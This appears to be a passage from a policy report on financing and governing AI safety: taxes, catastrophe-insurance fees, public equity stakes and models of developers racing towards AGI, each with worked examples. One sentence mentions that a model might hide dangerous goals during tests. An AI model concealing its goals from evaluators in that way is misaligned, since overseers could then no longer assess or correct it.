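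The academic case for a token tax is also mainly economic. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, define it as a surcharge on model use at the point of sale. At a 10% rate, a provider would owe the government 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it billed. They would tax only final consumption, so a business that bought tokens to make another product would not pay. They want the tax to replace revenue that governments lose if AI displaces workers, and to give countries that use AI but do not host it a share of the proceeds.

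Providers could under-report their sales, so Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check token counts without seeing inside the model. If that failed, the cloud company would apply a standard charge based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the model's workings. The method is untested. A project seeking donations on the funding website Manifund still lists reliable auditing and the legal obstacles among its research questions. Some cloud companies also own AI models or shares in developers, so they would be checking sales they profit from.

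The main safety gap in a token tax is that it doesn't cover training. A developer could train a dangerous model, use it only inside the company and owe nothing. A tax on computing operations would cover that training, but Irwin and colleagues rate it as a greater threat to innovation than a token tax.

*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, an economist's critique, distinguishes two kinds of compute tax, one on owning chips and data centres and one on using them. An owner would pay the ownership tax even on an idle chip, and so would have a reason to keep the chip in use. Pausing a training run would reduce the usage tax, so that tax is better for a developer that stops to investigate a fault.

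One older proposal links a levy directly to catastrophic risk. *Data Taxation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests taxing training data to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence and spending some of the proceeds on safety research. A levy that slows the industry also shrinks its tax base, so its sponsors would have to decide whether delay or revenue mattered more.

### When a profit tax encourages more risk

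A government could instead tax developers' profits to pay for safety, but this can encourage them to take larger risks. Domar and Musgrave explained why in *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking* (1944), using the example of an investor who divides money between a risky investment and cash. If the government taxes gains and gives full relief for losses, it takes the same share of both. The investor then bears less risk on each dollar invested and can respond by putting more into the risky investment.

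For example, suppose a developer puts 100 into a project that has a 60% chance of gaining 50 and a 40% chance of losing 40. With a 20% tax and full relief for losses, the gain falls to 40 and the loss to 32. If the developer raises its investment to 125, the after-tax gain and loss return to 50 and 40.

| | No tax, 100 invested | 20% tax, 100 invested | 20% tax, 125 invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain if the project succeeds | 50 | 40 | 50 |
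| Developer's loss if the project fails | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |

The last row adds harm to outsiders to Domar and Musgrave's argument, using an invented figure of 10 for every 100 invested. The government shares the losses in the developer's accounts, but the tax does nothing about this harm, which grows with the project. The tax would raise 3.5 on average. If all of it were spent on safety, that spending would have to prevent at least 2.5 of harm to offset the increase.

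This differs from the profit tax in the earlier worked example, where the developer had only two plans and could not change the size of either. A real developer falls between these cases, because a chip shortage may stop it from expanding. The exact match between the first and last columns also depends on cash earning nothing.

If the government taxed gains but gave no relief for losses, the project would gain 40 or lose 40, and its average return would drop from 14 to 8, rather than to 11.2 as it would under full relief. The developer would then have reason to invest less. Many tax systems let a company deduct losses only from profits in other years, so the relief is worth less to a start-up that may fail before it makes a profit.

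### Government insurance against catastrophes

A risk fee is based on the danger rather than the developer's sales or profits. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes one as part of a compulsory insurance programme for disasters too large for commercial insurers. The government would agree to cover developers' liability for such disasters. In return, every developer above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run. The size threshold would depend on effective compute, which is the number of computing operations adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

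A government agency would estimate how much damage each type of disaster would do, and experts would estimate how likely it was. Suppose the experts put the chance that a training run leads to a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000. A fee equal to the expected damage would be $100 million. If new safety research convinced them that the chance was half as large, the fee would fall to $50 million.

The idea has a precedent in nuclear power, where the US government charged operators for a similar guarantee. The fee was each plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed rate, so running a plant more carefully did not lower it. Trout argues that the fee therefore gave operators no reason to reduce risk, except by building a smaller plant.

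His own proposal may have the same problem. He recommends that the fee depend on effective compute, and one of his sample survey questions is how likely an AI trained with a given amount of it is to cause a disaster. Two developers with equally large training runs could then pay the same fee even if only one had tested its model properly. To reward the careful developer, the survey would have to cover each company's precautions, and the experts would need enough access to judge them.

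*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) suggested guarantee schemes, funded at least partly by the AI industry, for victims who could not win compensation in court. The schemes were mainly meant to pay claims quickly and give companies legal certainty. Such a scheme can help victims, but it may not make anyone more careful unless contributions vary with risk.

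Trout would use the fees to help pay for safety research that all developers can share. Left to themselves, developers would underfund it, since each could wait for another to pay. He proposes quadratic financing, in which developers choose projects to support and the government adds money according to how many of them contribute. The total for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

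total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If one developer gives a project $3 million, the government adds nothing. If three developers give $1 million each, the total is (1 + 1 + 1)², or $9 million, of which the government adds $6 million. The formula favours research that several developers find useful over research that helps only one.

It also makes fraud possible, because a developer that secretly split its $3 million among three fake contributors would collect the extra $6 million. Trout acknowledges this and calls for safeguards. He expects projects would need little vetting, because developers would support whatever lowered their fees. This only works if the fees track the real danger, since otherwise developers could use the matching money for research that helped their products.

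### Who can estimate the risk

Nobody has a reliable way to measure the chance that a particular AI system will cause a catastrophe. Faivre and Cen call estimates of a catastrophe's probability and expected harm inherently speculative. In the example above, if experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the fee could be anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion.

These estimates would improve very slowly with experience. If developers carried out 200 large training runs, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster, there would still be an 82% chance of no disaster. If the risk was 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 98%. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence about which estimate was right, although the correct fee would be ten times as high at the greater risk.

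Developers know most about their own systems but have a reason to understate the danger. Trout proposes regularly surveying both developers and independent experts. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people for their answers even when the truth is unknown. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Answers that are more common than predicted earn more.

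Suppose 40% of experts choose "above 1 in 1,000" when the average prediction for that answer was 25%. Their standard score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two, about 0.47. If the other 60% chose "below 1 in 1,000" and the average prediction for it was 75%, their score is about −0.22. The method relies on the fact that people who hold a view tend to think it more widespread than others do, so each expects their honest answer to be more common than predicted.

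Respondents do best by answering honestly only if they expect enough of the others to be honest too. Trout would therefore have independent experts make up most of the respondents, fine anyone who colluded and reward whistleblowers. He would also consider ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. This would remove the developer's reason to understate its own risk, but it could still exaggerate its competitors' risks.

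Experts can also be wrong when they answer honestly. The method elicits their beliefs, so if they all rely on the same mistaken theory, it will pay them for reporting it. Trout cites studies that support the method in general but says it needs more testing. Those studies could not check its accuracy on AI catastrophes, because there is no record of such events to compare with the answers.

Another option is to make developers pay extra for smaller accidents that resemble the feared catastrophe. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts do this through punitive damages, which have the advantage of responding to actual events. Trout objects that suitable accidents might be hard to find, that juries' estimates would vary widely, and that developers might spend money on lawyers instead of safety. A fee set in advance gives developers a clearer price but depends much more on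 opinion.

A crude fee could still be useful if it ranked developers correctly by risk. If an assessor can tell that one company monitors its models' actions and another does not, charging the second more gives it a reason to start monitoring, even if both fees are far from the true expected harm. The case is weaker for differences nobody can observe, which may include whether a model has dangerous goals that it hides in tests.

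### Audits, fines and subsidies for ordinary errors

For everyday errors, such as toxic replies, governments have more to go on. Tsoy compares ways to reduce them in the October 2026 model of an AI supplier and the competing businesses that use its model. The supplier can buy safety training that benefits every business, and each business can then add its own. When the businesses do some of this training themselves, the total amount behind each one's model is:

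k = (β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

Here b measures how costly accidents are to the business, λ is its price for a unit of safety training, A is how strongly its profits depend on its costs, and β is how quickly accidents fall as training increases.

A fine for accidents raises b, while a subsidy for safety training lowers λ. If β is 1, either doubling b or halving λ raises the amount of safety training by about 41% and cuts the accident rate by about 29%. The fine reduces the companies' profits, whereas the subsidy uses public money.

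| Measure | Effect on safety | Effect on profits | Main cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits that enforce a minimum level | Positive if the minimum is above what companies would choose anyway | Unclear if the minimum is moderate, negative if it is strict | Auditing |
| Higher fines for accidents | Positive | Negative | Enforcement |
| Subsidy for safety training | Positive if it reaches the company that would add to the total | Positive | The subsidy |

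A subsidy can easily go to the wrong company. If businesses already do some safety training, a modest subsidy to their supplier leads it to do more, but the businesses cut theirs by the same amount, so total safety stays the same. A modest audit requirement for the supplier has the same result. The government would do better to subsidise the businesses, unless they rely entirely on the supplier for safety training, in which case it should subsidise the supplier. Tsoy adds that taxes on the businesses could fund part of the supplier's subsidy, combining a levy with something like a safety credit.

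None of the three measures reduces total safety in Tsoy's model, although strict rules could drive the supplier out of the market or lead businesses to stop using AI. This result depends on the assumptions. Tsoy notes that in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues (2025), with one supplier and one business, weak regulation could lower safety investment.

Tsoy also assumes that audits work perfectly and that spending on safety training reduces errors. Relabelling therefore cannot happen in the model, which makes subsidies in particular look better than they should. Because the model covers only ordinary errors, it offers little guidance on catastrophes, where a fine could far exceed what a company can pay.

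## Public shares in AI profits

A government can also collect a share of AI profits for the public by owning part of a developer. But the same government sets the safety rules, and a rule that delays a profitable model would reduce the value of its shares.

Some compute programmes already involve small public stakes. The UK has a right of first refusal on later investment in some start-ups, and South Korea plans to take shares in return for its largest awards. The American proposals of 2026 would go much further and include companies that receive no public compute.

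### Dividends, votes and a delayed release

A passive stake gives the government part of the dividends and of any rise in the share price, but no say in the company's decisions. It would reduce the private owners' gains from the fast and careful plans by the same proportion, like the profit tax in the earlier example, so they would still prefer the fast plan.

Votes can change the outcome, because a public owner can consider losses that don't appear in the company's accounts. In the example, a public owner that counted outsiders' losses would vote against the fast plan, but one that cared only about dividends would vote for it.

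A stake can also affect how the government regulates. Suppose that delaying a model for more tests would cost its developer $2 billion in pre-tax profit and prevent $3 billion of expected harm to outsiders (invented figures). A regulator that counted all the harm would require the delay. But a regulator that gave the harm less weight, perhaps because it might not happen until after the next election, could be swayed by the income the government would lose.

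The table shows how much of the harm a government would have to count to prefer the delay. It assumes that the developer pays the 21% US corporate tax and that, apart from the harm it counts, the government considers only its own income.

| Government's stake | Its share of profit, including tax | Income it loses from the delay | Share of the harm it must count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | $0.42 billion | 14% |
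| 5% | 25% | $0.50 billion | 17% |
| 50% | 60.5% | $1.21 billion | 40% |

A 5% stake makes little difference here because the government already has a larger interest through the tax, but a 50% stake nearly triples the income at risk. Either stake could have a greater political effect than these sums suggest, since a fall in a public fund's share price is easier to see than a fall in future tax receipts.

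### The Sanders bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, published in June 2026, would place half the equity of every large AI company in a public fund. It would apply to companies with over $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, advanced robotics or large AI models. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work within 90 days.

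Each company would have to issue the fund as many new shares as it already has, which would halve the existing owners' stake without raising any money. It would have to do this for every class of share, so the fund would get half the votes even where founders hold shares with extra voting power.

The tax would also apply whenever a company issued more shares. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, already half owned by the fund, raises $10 billion from new investors. It must give the fund as many new shares as it sells. The company is then worth $110 billion, of which the fund owns $55 billion and the new investors own $10 billion. The earlier private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to borrow instead, and the fixed payments on debt can make a delay harder to afford.

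A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose representatives for each company's board. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The representatives could put these goals ahead of the company's profits without legal liability, so they could argue for delaying a dangerous model even at great expense. But the commission would have exactly half the votes, so it could block a motion that needed a majority but would need some private support to pass one.

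The bill also bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. American Action Forum, a US policy group, doubts that anyone could enforce this ban, because the representatives on every board would have the same goals. If enforced, the ban could hinder safety. In Gan's racing model, a common limit on capability research achieved much more than restraint by one company, but a commission that voted for the same slowdown at several competitors might break the law. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, so his bill would need an exception for safety.

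The fund's payments could create pressure in the other direction. Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that an annual payout of 5% could give every American more than $1,000. That comes to $350 billion a year. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so most of the cash would have to come from dividends. Private owners would receive equal dividends on their half, bringing the total to about $700 billion a year. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together generated cash at roughly that rate in the first nine months of 2026, but spent even more on capital projects.

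Sanders told AP that the public would not lose money "even if there is a bust in the bubble" (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026). The government would pay nothing for the shares, but households that relied on the payments would lose income in a slump and might then press the commission to put profits first.

The bill had no number when Sanders released its text, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that it had no cosponsors. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave the bill virtually no chance of passing. It also noted that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, limits its stake in any public company to 10%.

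### OpenAI's 5% and Anthropic's taxes

In April 2026, OpenAI called for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In July, the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that every leading American developer contribute the same percentage to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) reports that the government would pay no cash for the shares.

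The stake's value has since risen with OpenAI's. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) describes a November funding round that would make a 5% stake worth $62.5 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that value each year, about 340 million Americans would each receive roughly $9. Payments that small would give voters little reason to oppose a delay.

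The plan was at a very early stage in July and might have needed an act of Congress. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that President Trump said "I might" when TIME asked him about taking stakes in the two companies in an interview around the start of October. He pointed to the 2025 deal in which the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chip maker Intel and took no board seat. A similar stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in OpenAI's releases but no board seat from which to argue for delaying them.

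Anthropic's position is less settled than its reputation for preferring taxes suggests. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that taxes on AI companies could pay for a universal basic income. He has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from AI models, though this is an idea rather than a bill. But Sanders's bill quotes an Anthropic proposal for a sovereign wealth fund to "shape the sector's behavior". CoinGape, citing Reuters, reports that as of July Anthropic had not discussed public ownership with the Trump administration.

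A revenue tax produces cash immediately. At 3%, Anthropic would have owed about $0.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A 5% stake would be worth $48 billion at the $965 billion valuation AP reported, but the government would receive no cash until the company paid dividends or the fund sold shares.

The tax and the stake would give the government a similar financial interest in speed. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost Anthropic $1.12 billion in revenue, or $0.91 billion after savings. The government would lose about $34 million from the tax or $46 million from the stake. Neither sum is large enough to influence a serious decision about safety.

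### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would spread ownership of AI companies by encouraging people and governments around the world to buy shares. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Governments would regulate these companies and promise not to nationalise them or impose confiscatory taxes. That promise would rule out measures such as a 50% tax paid in shares.

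An AI company could partly separate profit from control by giving some shares more votes than others. In one illustration, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, while shares with 10 or 1,000 votes would go to narrower groups, such as citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. A single country might be limited to 20% of the company. The host government could still block an unsafe product or halt development until the company met safety standards.

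Bostrom argues that wide ownership of an AI company would give powerful people, such as investors and officials, a reason to defend the company's property rights instead of seizing it. Rival countries could share in the profits and in control, which might make them slightly less willing to race. Shareholders may also care about more than profit, because AGI could transform their own lives.

How careful this last effect makes shareholders depends on how many people own shares and how large the expected harm is. Suppose an early release earns shareholders $2 billion and causes $3 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over 8 billion people. Each person's share of the harm is about 38 cents. With 10 million equal shareholders, each gains $200, far more than they lose. They would lose overall only if more than about 5.3 billion people owned equal shares. If the expected harm is $300 billion,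 that number falls to about 53 million. Wide ownership therefore protects much better against catastrophes than against smaller harms.

Actual share ownership is far from equal. Bostrom estimates its global Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, at 0.90–0.92. He notes that the figure would be higher, at 0.96, for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. The comparison supports his claim that open investment is fairer than American nationalisation, but the largest shareholders would still gain the most from an early release and usually have the most votes.

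Critics object that the plan would bring enormous profits to founders and early investors, who they say increased the danger by starting or funding the race. Defenders can answer that governments could still tax very large gains at higher rates, and that confiscating past investments would undermine the property rights on which the plan depends. This answer addresses part of the unfairness, but it does less to answer the objection that the plan legitimises the race, because every pension fund or government that buys shares gains a reason to want the company to keep growing.

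A government can also speed up the race directly by buying newly issued shares, which gives the developer money for more compute. Buying existing shares from other investors doesn't give the developer any money, although the extra demand may raise the share price and make later fundraising cheaper.

### Whether governments go easier on what they own

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) warned that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the company's releases. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports a stronger claim from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that a government cannot stay neutral towards an AI company it partly owns. Both are predictions, but older industries offer some evidence.

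*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private organisations' compliance with US laws on clean air and safe drinking water. Public organisations broke the rules more often and were less likely to face penalties. Konisky and Teodoro argue that public bodies can resist regulation through political channels and that the usual penalties may have less effect on them than on companies.

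The finding supports the critics, but it applies poorly to a passive 5% stake, because private shareholders would still own 95% of the developer and bear most of any fine. The study also covers organisations that governments own and run, so it does not isolate the effect of a regulator's wish for profit.

State ownership does not always prevent tough regulation. In October 2016 the French nuclear safety authority ordered the electricity company EDF to shut down five reactors to inspect their steam generators. The state owned about 85% of EDF at the time, and winter, when electricity demand is highest, was approaching. The authority was independent of the ministers who managed the state's shares, which probably made the order easier to give.

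Tobacco policy also varies among governments that own cigarette makers. Japan's finance ministry holds about a third of Japan Tobacco and also has power over the warnings on cigarette packets. Thailand has a state-owned cigarette maker, yet in 2019 it became the first country in Asia to require plain packaging, after its health ministry had championed tobacco control for years. Two countries are too few to establish that separating the owner from the regulator made the difference, but the contrast is consistent with the French case.

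Sanders's commission would be a separate body. Its members would serve fixed terms, and the president could remove them only for serious failings. The commission would still sit within the Treasury, which collects taxes from the same companies. The Intel model has no comparable separation, because the administration that holds the shares also decides how strictly to oversee AI.

American policy in 2026 suggests that ownership may matter less than other motives. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI's offer became public days after the US government delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. In September, Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, citing competition with China. The government owned no part of OpenAI on either occasion.

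## How many developers to fund, and how generously

A funder with a fixed pool of compute can spread it over many developers or concentrate it on a few. South Korea has cut its contest from five teams to three and given each remaining team more processors. It did this to get stronger models, but the choice may also affect safety, because a developer's reasons to hurry depend partly on how many others it is racing and how much compute they all have.

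*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) first set out the argument against having many developers. In its model, several teams race to build the first AI, and each can improve its chance of winning by skimping on precautions. Whether a disaster follows depends only on how careful the winner was. Extra teams can raise the danger, and so can enmity, meaning how much a team would mind a rival's victory. These effects are greatest when taking risks matters more than skill. Knowing more about the other teams can also make the race more dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a similar race, in which a firm that cuts safety to gain speed encourages its competitors to do the same.

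### Splitting a fixed pool between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total budget is split among more firms, they spend a larger share of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

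Whether a funder should be generous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. Below it, each firm expects to gain from AGI's arrival, even after allowing for the danger, while above it, every firm expects to lose but still races. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

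Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe once it arrives if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but raises that risk if there are more.

A made-up race, simpler than the paper's, shows how timing can produce this reversal. The first firm to reach AGI wins a prize worth 1, unless its AGI causes a catastrophe, in which case every firm loses 0.5. The chance of catastrophe equals the share of resources that the winner put into speed. A firm that put everything into speed would take 20 years on average to reach AGI with scarce resources, or two years with ten times as many. Firms discount the future at 10% a year, and each chooses the split between speed and safety that is best for itself, given what the others do.

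| Number of firms | Risk with scarce resources | Risk with ten times as many | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.9% | 27.9% | Positive |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% | Zero |
| 8 | 35.2% | 36.6% | Negative |

With two firms, AGI is worth having, and each firm hurries partly to get it sooner. Extra resources shorten the wait, so hurrying saves less time and the firms can put more into safety. With eight firms, AGI has negative value for each, so each has a reason to delay it. But if the other seven have plenty of resources, AGI will come soon anyway. Holding back would then delay it only slightly, so each firm puts more into speed.

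In the same example, the risk rises from 27.9% to 35.9% if eight firms share the resources that two well-supplied firms had.

Consolidation can therefore help in some markets. Dziuda suggests that a government first limit the number of competitors, then give the remaining ones enough resources to pursue both safety and new capabilities. The order matters because generous support for a crowded field could make the race more dangerous. However, the critical number for the real industry is unknown, so a funder can't tell from the model whether the number of leading developers is above or below it.

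Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can improve the outcome in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, such a developer could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

The effect of a public developer on risk may depend on whether it adds a competitor or replaces one. Suppose a public project joins the two well-supplied firms in the invented race, with the same resources as each of them, and puts only 10% of its resources into speed. The private firms become slightly less careful, but the overall risk still falls from 27.9% to 26.1% because the public project sometimes wins. If the project instead replaces one of the private firms, the remaining firm becomes more careful and the overall risk falls to 20%. In this example, a government would reduce risk more by converting an existing developer than by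 creating a new one.

### Why each company counts only part of the danger

Gan's model of three AI companies in a race quantifies their incentive to hurry. Each company has its own compute and chooses what share to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys all three businesses, but each company considers only the loss of its own.

Gan weighs the danger that a company counts against what it gains by arriving early. The result is a hurdle, the amount by which another month's delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it:

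hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

In the baseline, there are three companies (N = 3), and each discounts the future at 0.25% a month (r). The prize is half of the total value at stake (π = 0.5). κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. It is set at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a competitor by 2.5. With these values, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

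Under a common rule that served the three companies' joint interests, a month's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger by just 0.25%. The rule would be based on the danger to all three companies, and none would lose its place in the race because they would all slow down together.

The table covers the companies' progress from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, on the assumption that 5% of compute goes to safety.

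| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of this period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
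| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research, leaving it 0.06% of compute. That share still allows progress under the model's assumption that the total supply doubles every six months. A government willing to accept only a year's delay would reduce the risk much less, leaving a 47% probability of catastrophe.

As noted earlier, when every company devotes 25% of its compute to safety, the probability is still 53.6% if they keep racing, but 4.1% if a common rule also limits their speed. The speed limit accounts for most of that difference, since it lowers the probability to 5.8% even when only 5% of compute goes to safety.

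The safety requirement achieves less partly because the companies respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, which leaves nothing for customers. This response is probably exaggerated, because Gan leaves customer revenue out of the companies' payoffs, and a real developer would lose a lot of money by serving nobody. A safety requirement might therefore reduce the danger more than it does in the model.

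Restraint by one company has a limited effect. If one of the three cuts capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is about a quarter of the drop under a rule that binds all three.

### How the results change with the scenario

The 18 months and the 75% are both assumptions from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The table shows how the results of Gan's model change when one assumption changes.

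| Assumption | Probability of catastrophe if companies race | Probability under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 5.8% |
| The danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75% | 25% | 3.8% |
| The period at full speed lasts 9 months | 77% | 9.8% |
| The period at full speed lasts 36 months | 66% | 3.8% |
| A head start matters half as much | 49% | 5.8% |
| A head start matters twice as much | 81% | 5.8% |
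| Safety research is 25% more productive | 66% | 4.9% |
| Safety research is 25% less productive | 89% | 7.4% |

The common rule is safer in every row, by about 21 to 82 percentage points. In the row on more productive safety research, companies offset part of the safety gain by raising the share of their compute that goes to capability research. The probability falls to 66%, but it would have fallen to 63% if they had kept that share at 50%.

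The cause of the haste is less certain than its effect. In the baseline, removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each company must already count all the danger its own research adds, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. If the danger at full speed is 25%, the two figures are 69% and 20%. The contest and the uncounted danger reinforce each other, so neither's contribution can be given as a single percentage.

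The case for slowing down depends mainly on the assumption that safety knowledge accumulates over time. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If safety knowledge did not accumulate, a delay would only expose the companies to their existing systems for longer, and even the common rule would not slow them down.

### Where the models disagree

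In all these models, competition can lead developers to take more risk than they would choose together, but the models differ on whether having three or four developers is worse than having two.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached a different answer from the one in his later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, and a catastrophe depends only on the least careful developer. In equilibrium all the developers choose the same level of restriction, even if some fear a catastrophe more than others. The pressure on each to loosen its restrictions is:

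pressure = α × (N − 1) × v ÷ (N × (N + v))

N is the number of developers and α measures how decisive extra power is. v is what the most reckless developer would gain by winning, relative to what it would lose in a catastrophe. If v is 0.5 and α is 1, the pressure is 0.100 with two developers, 0.083 with four and 0.051 with eight. It falls because a little extra power is less likely to decide who wins when there are more developers. The pressure is highest with two developers whenever v is below 1. If v is 3, it peaks at 0.333 with three developers.

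Gan's model contains the same expression. In Gan's baseline, the industry's total danger at a given research share does not depend on the number of companies, so each company's portion shrinks as others join. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the contest's part of the hurdle follows Polborn's formula and also peaks at three companies. Companies may then do less capability research as their number grows. Total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one company to five, because every company can cause a catastrophe. In Polborn's model, another developer that is as careful as the rest adds no danger of its own. The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether dangers add up across developers.

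| Model | What an extra developer brings | Source of the catastrophe | Effect of more developers on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Another team in the race | The winner's lack of care | Can rise |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Another claim on a fixed pool | Too little spending on safety | Rises |
| Polborn | Another competitor, with no limit on resources | The least careful developer | Falls beyond two if v is below 1 |
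| Gan | Another company with its own compute | A failure at any company | Rises in the calculated cases |

A public supercomputer is a fixed pool of compute, but the developers that use it may also compete with private companies that have their own. Real funding decisions therefore fall between these models. The models also count only developers with a real chance of winning. A start-up that receives 20,000 GPU hours is not another contender for AGI, so a programme can give many small grants without making the race more crowded. South Korea's cut from five teams to three hardly changed the number of leading developers worldwide. The number of developers funded matters much more when an award is large enough to create a new leader or keep a failing one in the race.

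Fear of a larger catastrophe may not slow developers down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the cost of a catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out when each decides whether to move first. In Gan's account, it does not cancel out fully, because a company that slows down lowers the danger to its own business. A funder that publicises the danger to promote caution would therefore be relying on developers to believe that their own choices affect it.

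The models also treat information differently. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop permanently at any time. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where continuing would not be worth the danger even if the other had stopped. A firm can stop first because it knows that its competitor will notice and then prefer to stop too. The same reasoning extends to more than two firms. But if firms learn too slowly that a competitor has stopped, or each thinks the other is likely never to stop, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster information can also do harm at intermediate levels of trust, because it encourages each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

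In Gan's model, companies fix their research shares in advance and cannot respond to one another in this way, which helps explain why a voluntary pledge to slow down fails. But sharing another kind of information, capability findings, works very well in the model. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign competitors could use whatever they published.

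These results differ from the warning from Armstrong and colleagues partly because the developers learn different things. A developer can be pushed to hurry if it learns that a competitor is close behind, but it can be safe for it to stop if it has proof that the competitor has stopped. A funder would therefore have to choose what recipients reveal to each other, since more visibility is not always better.

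There is not yet enough real-world evidence to settle how competitors respond to restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a credible commitment by one firm to make the others slow down. Gan finds that competitors' response depends on the size of the prize, and that they do not respond at all to small changes in the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on the measures' long-term effectiveness is limited.

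### What concentration gives up

Funding fewer developers may reduce outside scrutiny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer's safety team has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault in a widely used training method. If three teams check it independently, the chance that all of them miss the fault is 0.8%. With a single developer, it is 20%. The advantage of more developers is smaller if the teams use the same tests or hide their findings from each other.

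The same arithmetic can also support concentrating compute among fewer developers. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, each extra developer that could cause a catastrophe on its own raises the total risk. Spreading compute therefore protects better against faults that other teams can catch than against accidents that a single team can cause.

A funder could seek both benefits by giving compute for training to one or two developers, who would build the most capable models, and compute for testing to several independent teams, who would examine them. This would follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate work that is easy to measure from work that is not. But the teams could scrutinise the models properly only if the developers gave them enough access.

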